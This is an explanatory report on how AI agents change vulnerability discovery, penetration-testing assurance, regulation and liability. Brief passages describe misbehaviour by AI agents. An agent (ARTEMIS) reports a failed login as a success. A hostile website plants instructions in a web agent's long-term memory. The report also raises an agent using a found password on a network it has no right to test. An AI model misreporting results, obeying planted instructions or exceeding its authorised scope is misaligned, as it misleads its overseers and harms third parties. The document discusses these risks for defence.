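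Fuzzers also stop at a crash, and somebody then has to work out whether it is exploitable. AI agents can go on to write the exploit and use it against a live network, and fuzzing offers no precedent for that. Chauvin thinks AI intrusions strongly favour attackers and may remain a problem long after unknown flaws have become scarce.

### An exploit proves itself, but a defence does not

Another argument that attackers have the long-run advantage is based on how developers train AI models. They let a model attempt a task many times and reward success, which requires an easy, automatic way to recognise success. Montenegro (2026), in *Why AI Learned to Attack Before It Learned to Defend*, argues that attacks meet this requirement because an exploit either runs or it doesn't. There is no equally easy way to check that a system is safe, since one that nobody has broken into may still be vulnerable.

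Montenegro concludes that better models will widen the attackers' lead about as often as they narrow it. The argument assumes that defenders need to prove a whole system safe. But for much of their work, they only need to know whether a particular flaw is real and whether a fix removes it, and a working exploit helps with both. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that defenders should also run attacking agents on their own systems to predict which flaws real attackers will exploit, so they can fix those first.

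This reply has limits because a flaw may still be exploitable even if an agent fails to exploit it, as Montenegro also notes. A fix that stops one exploit may also leave another route open or break something else, as some of the automatic fixes for the DARPA flaws did. The asymmetry is therefore real for repairs, but attackers who want to stay hidden also have no easy way to test whether they have succeeded.

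Montenegro, an industry analyst, does not measure the effect. The 2025 experiment in which agents attacked and defended about equally well is weak evidence against Montenegro's argument. A cheap automatic test for whole defences would refute it more decisively. Until one exists, Montenegro expects defenders to favour measures they can check, such as installed patches, divided networks and phishing-resistant logins.

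### Five things Schneier does not know

Schneier explains what the outcome depends on in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*. He uses "instant software" to mean programs that an AI writes on demand for one person or organisation and that may be deleted after use.

| Unknown | Defenders do better if |
| --- | --- |
| How well AI finds flaws without the source code | Attackers struggle with commercial programs |
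| How good AI becomes at writing secure code | New programs ship with few flaws |
| How fast AI writes reliable fixes and customers install them | Fixes arrive before attacks |
| How plentiful and how subtle the remaining flaws are, and how well attackers coordinate | Flaws are few and attackers work separately |
| Whether attackers can manipulate defensive AI | Planted instructions fail or do little harm |

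Schneier is most hopeful about new software. An attacker usually can't get a copy of a program written for one company, and a flaw in it exposes only that company. But some instant software will stay in use for years, and people will share parts of it. Cheap agents also make it affordable to attack a system that only one company uses, so being unusual protects it less.

He is less hopeful about old software, especially in internet-connected devices and industrial plants, which often have no security team and sometimes cannot accept updates. If defenders can find flaws in this software but not fix them, he expects attackers to concentrate on it. The fallback would be to shield it with an AI-run filter.

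In the essay *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron describe how customers could use their own agents to find and repair flaws in the programs they run, without waiting for a slow supplier's official fix. A bad repair could break the program, and it is unclear who would be liable. Licence agreements would also have to change, because suppliers currently control when customers get security fixes.

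Defenders have fared badly so far because vulnerabilities are fixed much more slowly than they are found. AI reviewers have resisted the few public attempts to mislead them, but their published failure rates are too high for an agent with broad permissions.

### What policy and access can change

In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) argues that the balance between attackers and defenders is "not predetermined". Withers thinks AI has mostly helped defenders so far because they can watch large networks at machine speed and share what they learn. Three developments could reverse this: higher costs for running the best models, attacks that need no human at any stage, and unreliable AI, which harms defenders more than attackers who don't mind collateral damage.

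The cost argument is a direct objection to Chauvin. Running an older scanner on more code costs almost nothing, but using a language model costs money for everything it reads and writes. If a deep search costs $2,000 per component, a company with 5,000 components would pay $10 million to search them all, while an attacker could search 50 promising ones for $100,000. Withers also thinks complex software has an "effectively inexhaustible" number of flaws. If so, each stronger model would find more, and dense searching would never finish.

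Two things favour defenders. The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, according to Withers, so a complete search that is too expensive today may soon be affordable. Defenders can also share the cost, because one search of a common library protects everyone who installs the fix. Attackers can reuse a flaw against many targets too, but sharing it with other attackers makes it more likely to be discovered.

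Withers recommends research funding that favours defence, better testing of models' hacking abilities, clearer liability for the harm they cause, stronger security at AI companies and proper enforcement of export controls. These measures could change who gets strong models first, but probably not for long. Montenegro reports that in July 2026 the British and American AI testing institutes estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months a year earlier. Restricting a new model therefore gives defenders roughly as much time as a large organisation needs to halve its number of open flaws.

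Funding repairs would help defenders for longer than giving them a head start. But support for defence can backfire when the same tool also helps attackers find flaws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats how to steer the balance between attackers and defenders as an open question.

### Software makers, volunteers and everyone else

The argument for a lasting defensive advantage is strongest for well-funded software makers, which come closest to meeting Chauvin's assumptions. They have the source code, can search it before release and can pay people to fix the flaws they find. If they also update their customers' copies automatically, as Mozilla does, few old versions remain for attackers to exploit. However, their products also contain open-source code that somebody else maintains.

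Volunteer projects can now get vulnerability searches cheaply or free, but they still lack people to deal with the results. Even the Linux kernel's security list has had to add maintainers. Attackers could exploit overworked maintainers by hiding a new flaw in a proposed fix. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research that puts the attacker's cost at about a thousandth of the defender's, with automatic systems catching only about 62% of such attempts. For these projects, the long-run advantage depends more on whether maintainers are paid for their time than on better models.

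Organisations that use software but do not write it, such as hospitals and town councils, cannot make most of their programs safer themselves. They benefit when suppliers ship fewer flaws, but until then they have more fixes to install. Small organisations can also no longer count on attackers overlooking them. Chauvin thinks AI intrusions could raise the already large cost of cybercrime to vulnerable people tenfold or more.

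The long-run advantage also depends on whether defenders use AI themselves. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares a fourfold AI speed-up for both sides with one for attackers alone, and the expected number of open flaws rises substantially when only attackers speed up. A hospital could lack that speed-up for years after its software suppliers have gained an advantage over attackers.

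## What AI testing can and cannot assure about software

A hospital that buys a program usually can't search it for flaws, so it relies on the supplier's word that somebody competent did. The supplier's evidence is often a penetration test report with no serious findings. Such a report supports only the claim that this tester, with this access, model and budget, found no serious flaw in this version on this date.

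### How much a clean result depends on the test

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) tested seven models on the same 12 targets in the core of Windows. The best model found 116 unique bugs, the next best 56 and the weakest 4. The best model had found 51 of its 116 bugs after its first million tokens of output per target, so a test that stopped there would have missed more than half of them.

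An agent's findings also vary from run to run, because it doesn't search the same way twice. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten models, with four runs each, on 95 real flaws that AI tools had previously discovered. On average, one run found 68% of what the same model found in four. The best model found 65 flaws in four runs, so at the average rate a single run would find about 44, fewer than half of the 95. All forty runs together missed 11 flaws.

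A clean result still makes a serious flaw less likely. Suppose the online shop builds 100 new pages, 20 of them have a serious flaw, and its agent finds half of those flaws. Ten of the 90 pages that pass are flawed, so a page that passes has an 11% chance of having a serious flaw, down from 20% before testing. If the agent found 90% of the flaws, the chance would fall to about 2%.

Next month, an attacker might use a new model on the 90 pages that passed and find nine of the ten flaws that the first agent missed, even though the shop had not changed its code. Something similar happened to Firefox. A scan in February led to 22 fixes, and two months later a stronger model, used with better methods, found 271 more flaws. A supplier therefore has reason to retest a program when a much better model appears, as well as when the code changes.

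### What a test record must state

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (November 2026) sets out what an AI tester should disclose. The table lists its main requirements, plus a last row that follows from an argument in Sistany's *After Cheap Discovery* (2026).

| What to record | Why it matters |
| --- | --- |
| Version tested, date, model, instructions and tools | A change to any of these can change the result |
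| Accounts and access the tester had | A tester with one account can't check whether one customer can see another's data |
| Areas tested, partly tested and left out | Otherwise a reader may take an untested area for a safe one |
| Time limits, blocked actions and other restrictions | They can explain why the tester found nothing |
| Number of runs and the result of each | Reporting only the best run hides how much luck was involved |
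| Known flaws that the supplier has not fixed | Suppliers can find flaws and release the product anyway |

Sistany adds that the unfixed flaws tend to be the ones that are expensive to repair, because companies postpone that work. These repairs often require changes to a program's basic design.

For its stronger claims, the standard also requires an independent list of everything there was to test. If the shop has 200 pages and an agent finds and tests only 100, it has tested every page it found but only half the shop. Without the independent list, the agent could make its coverage look better by finding fewer pages.

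Even when reported honestly, coverage figures are a weak guide to how thorough a search was. In the Windows experiment, the number of functions (small units of code) that a model inspected had almost no relation to the number of bugs it found (rank correlation −0.04). The number of times the model ran the software had a modest correlation with bugs found, at 0.29. The Cloud Security Alliance accordingly asks how deeply an agent tested each area, as well as which areas it reached.

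Under the standard, changing an AI tester's model voids claims about the tester until somebody evaluates it again. This is sensible but inconvenient for a company that replaces its model every few months. Under OWASP's *Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard*, an early draft with 173 requirements for operating such systems safely, suppliers should also track model changes and tell customers about updates that affect behaviour.

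The Cloud Security Alliance standard has four lead authors, all of whom work for Terra Security, which sells AI penetration testing. Nobody can get a certificate yet, because the alliance has not published the documents that evaluators need. The standard also excludes continuous testing, so a company that tests every code change would have to make a separate claim for each bounded test.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

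When two testers work separately, their findings can be used to estimate how many flaws both missed. Geer (2015), in *The Undiscovered*, proposed estimating the total number of flaws in a program with capture-recapture, a method used to count fish in a lake.

Suppose one tester finds 40 flaws, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws. If that tester is equally good at finding all the others, 50 must be about half of the total, so the program has about 100:

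N = 40 × 50 ÷ 20 = 100

Together the testers found 40 + 50 − 20 = 70 different flaws, which leaves about 30 unfound. Geer recommends a slightly corrected formula, (41 × 51) ÷ 21 − 1, which gives a total of 99. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses the method to count betting markets, gives a formula for the estimate's variance. With these numbers, the 95% interval is about 76 to 121 flaws in total, or 6 to 51 unfound.

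The result depends heavily on the overlap.

| Flaws on both lists | Different flaws found | Estimated total | Estimated unfound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 80 | 200 | 120 |
| 20 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 67 | 7 |

Two similar AI models would find more of the same flaws. If the program really has 100 flaws and the models find 30 in common, they have missed 40, but the formula estimates only seven.

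Shared blind spots cause a further error. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies these methods to deaths in Gaza, lists among the usual assumptions that every member of the population has some chance of being counted. Suppose the program has 200 flaws, but both models can detect only the same 100. They could still find 40 and 50 flaws, with 20 in common. The estimated total would still be 100, which implies 30 unfound flaws, when there would actually be 130.

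Running one model twice makes this problem worse. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), an average run found 68% to 91% of what two runs of the same model found together. At 91%, two runs that together found 100 flaws would have 82 in common, and the formula would estimate a total of 101. The search would look nearly complete, but the estimate would cover only the flaws this model can detect.

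Different models help somewhat. In *HoF-Bench*, one run from each of the four leading models found an expected 68 flaws, compared with 65 for four runs of the best one. Twelve runs divided among three cheap models found 70, at about half the cost. Geer suggests at least three independent penetration tests of the same target. Combining people with unrelated models would be better still, though the estimate should usually be treated as a minimum. (It can also be too high, for example if two testers divide the program between them and therefore have little overlap.)

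Geer's second method estimates the original number of flaws from two successive searches, with the flaws from the first fixed before the second begins. If the first search finds n₁ flaws and the second finds n₂, the estimate is n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂). Aggarwal and Singh, in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, apply it to an invented AI search that finds 800 flaws and then 720, which gives 8,000. They conclude that software was always full of flaws, but invented numbers can't establish that. The method also assumes that both searches are equally good at finding flaws. Applied to the 22 and then 271 flaws found in Firefox, it gives an impossible total of about −2.

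### Checking the agent and cleaning up after it

According to Markovic, the San Bernardino review of 111 studies also warns against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it worked. It recommends an independent check of each action's effects, which would have caught the failed login that ARTEMIS reported as a success on the university network.

The Cloud Security Alliance normally requires an outsider to reproduce a flaw on the target itself before the finding counts as confirmed, so having a second model review the first model's report is not enough. Severity ratings also need checking. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published flaws as critical, while independent scorers and maintainers rated only one as critical.

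The reviewers also want every password or key that an agent finds to be recorded before the agent tries to use it. The record should include where the credential came from, who owns it, which system the agent may try it on, how the agent may check it and when it expires. Without this record, an agent that finds a supplier's password on the shop's server might use it to log in to the supplier's network, which the shop has no right to test.

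After the test, the agent should restore every file, service, permission, scheduled task and policy it changed, and evaluators should measure how completely it did so. A forgotten test account with administrator rights, for example, would be a new flaw. The reviewers also ask evaluators to measure the accounts an agent locks, the services it interrupts and the alarms it sets off. These measurements would let a buyer compare the harm an agent does with the flaws it finds.

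A tester who reuses an agent with long-term memory could carry an attack from one client to the next. One study in the review found that a hostile website could plant instructions in a web agent's long-term memory that affected its behaviour in later sessions on other sites.

### Designs that rule out whole classes of flaw

A test looks for individual flaws, but a good design can make some kinds of flaw impossible, however capable the attacker's model is.

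Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes the wrong part of memory. By Google's count, such errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more new code in these languages. But even a perfect rewrite in Rust would leave other flaws, including the shop's missing permission check and, by Stenberg's calculation, most of curl's recent vulnerabilities.

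Language models can translate old code into Rust, which reduces the work of a rewrite. But a translation can pass its tests and still be wrong, as happened with many of the automatic fixes for the DARPA flaws, and it changes far more code than a fix does. Rust also lets programmers switch off some of its protections in marked sections, so a careless translation could keep the old risks.

Formal proof gives stronger assurance than testing. Programmers write a precise specification of what the code must do, then prove mathematically that it always does so, and a proof-checking program verifies each step. The best-known example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its first proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, curl's 176,000 lines would take about 400 person-years.

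AI could reduce this cost considerably, even if the model is unreliable, because a sound checker rejects wrong proofs and the model's mistakes only waste time. Such a checker partly answers Montenegro's argument that defenders lack an automatic way to recognise success. But somebody still has to decide what to prove. If the specification doesn't require customers' photos to be private, a program that shows them to everyone can satisfy it. A proof also relies on assumptions about the hardware and any software it doesn't cover.

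Isolation limits what an attacker can do with a flaw. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) distinguishes defences that make a route into a system harder from boundaries that remove the route. The shop could process photos in a separate program with no access to its customer records, so an attacker who broke the image library would not reach those records. AI agents can test such a boundary cheaply, as Mozilla's did. Boundaries can have flaws too, and Firefox's sandbox had some.

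The simplest measure is to have less code, because a new model can't find a flaw in a feature that the company has deleted. An agent can help look for unused features, but a person should confirm that no customer depends on them. AI also makes new code easier to write, so a company may add features faster than it removes them.

### What the rules require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to other devices or networks. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to design these products securely, sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, test them effectively and regularly, and fix vulnerabilities without delay. The law doesn't require a human tester, so AI tests can count as part of this work, but a manufacturer whose product passes a test must still meet the other duties.

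A thorough test also creates obligations. Once an agent has shown that a flaw is exploitable, the manufacturer knows about it and can't simply ship the product. A manufacturer could try to avoid these obligations by choosing a weak tester, but that would be hard to reconcile with the duty to test effectively.

The Act's reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are using a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning to the authorities within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. This duty doesn't cover flaws that an AI scan finds but attackers aren't using.

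NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a set of recommended practices, including code review, testing, protecting the build process and responding to flaws. Developers can choose their own tools, so AI tests can provide evidence for the testing practices, but they can't show that a company follows the others. For example, a well-tested program could still reach users through a compromised pipeline.

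Payment-card rules are more specific about the tester. A qualified person or firm, organisationally independent of the system under test, must carry out the yearly penetration test, and the company must retest after fixing exploitable flaws. The card industry's guidance describes a penetration test as a manual process that may include automated tools. A test in which a qualified tester directs an agent and checks its results should fit that description, but one run by an unattended agent probably would not. The Cloud Security Alliance says its planned certificate would not by itself make a test acceptable under any rulebook or to any assessor.

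Firms that test banks and other regulated companies are cautious about letting AI act autonomously. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey by CREST, which accredits testing firms, of 26 providers of threat-led tests, which imitate particular groups of attackers. Of these providers, 81% used AI beyond experiments, but none of the 11 regulated providers that answered the question let it carry out tests autonomously. Waiting for human approval can slow a simulated attack and make the defenders look faster than they are, so CREST recommends recording such delays.

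### Who answers for a missed flaw

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer remains responsible for its product's security whichever tool it used to test it. A manufacturer that breaches its main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act largely exempts volunteers who develop open-source software outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds the open-source software curl into a dishwasher is responsible for the dishwasher's security.

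The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People can claim compensation if a defect, including a security flaw, injures them, damages their property or destroys personal data. In most cases a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of technical knowledge at the time. A clean report from a weak model would do little to support this defence if a widely available model could have found the flaw. Courts have not yet decided how thoroughly they will expect manufacturers to search for flaws.

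A testing firm's liability to its client depends mainly on the contract, and a firm that promises a careful test is not promising that no flaws remain. AI makes it harder to establish what went wrong. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports that practitioners at a CREST discussion named weak audit trails and unclear liability among the main risks. A Cloud Security Alliance standard requires anyone who claims that an AI test can replace part of a human one to state who is accountable and what the customer can do if the evidence is deficient, though the standard itself creates no liability.

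Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, reports that CREST added an optional AI accreditation in July, which makes firms' use of AI subject to its complaints and disciplinary process. Ten firms had obtained it by early September. The accreditation covers how responsibly a firm uses AI and doesn't measure how many flaws the firm finds.

### Human testers and their successors

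Most professional testers use AI for supporting work. In an earlier CREST survey of 62 providers in 19 countries, 69% used it in penetration testing; 47% used it for reporting and 44% for scanning, but only 9% used autonomous agents. Intruder found that 55% of organisations use AI penetration testing, which doesn't necessarily conflict with CREST's results because Intruder surveyed customers, who can buy AI tests without hiring a traditional firm.

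AI has not necessarily made professional tests cheaper. According to Jones, firms have to pay for checking, data controls and technical staff, and many use the time they save to investigate more deeply. Competition could still push down prices for simple tests. In the netidee article, Happe says many of these tests consist of working through a checklist, finding the easy flaws and writing a report. Happe's own research agent took full control of one or two of the three company domains in a practice network for less than €2. Happe expects that people will be needed for longer to test unusual systems and unstated assumptions.

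Junior testers learn by doing simple tests, so automating those tests could leave fewer people able to do the difficult ones. SANS says hands-on practice teaches testers to recognise when a finding is probably real and to adapt when their first attempt fails. It warns that relying on AI can weaken even experienced people's skills. Laurent Deheyer, a practitioner, told Solutions Magazine that "our junior staff need to learn to manage without AI."

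Firms could have juniors reproduce an agent's findings by hand, which would also provide the independent checks that the San Bernardino reviewers want. But this would mainly teach juniors to confirm flaws the agent has already found. To learn where to look, the skill that ARTEMIS lacked on the university network, they would need to search a system themselves before seeing the agent's results. Firms would have to pay for those hours even when the agent finds more.
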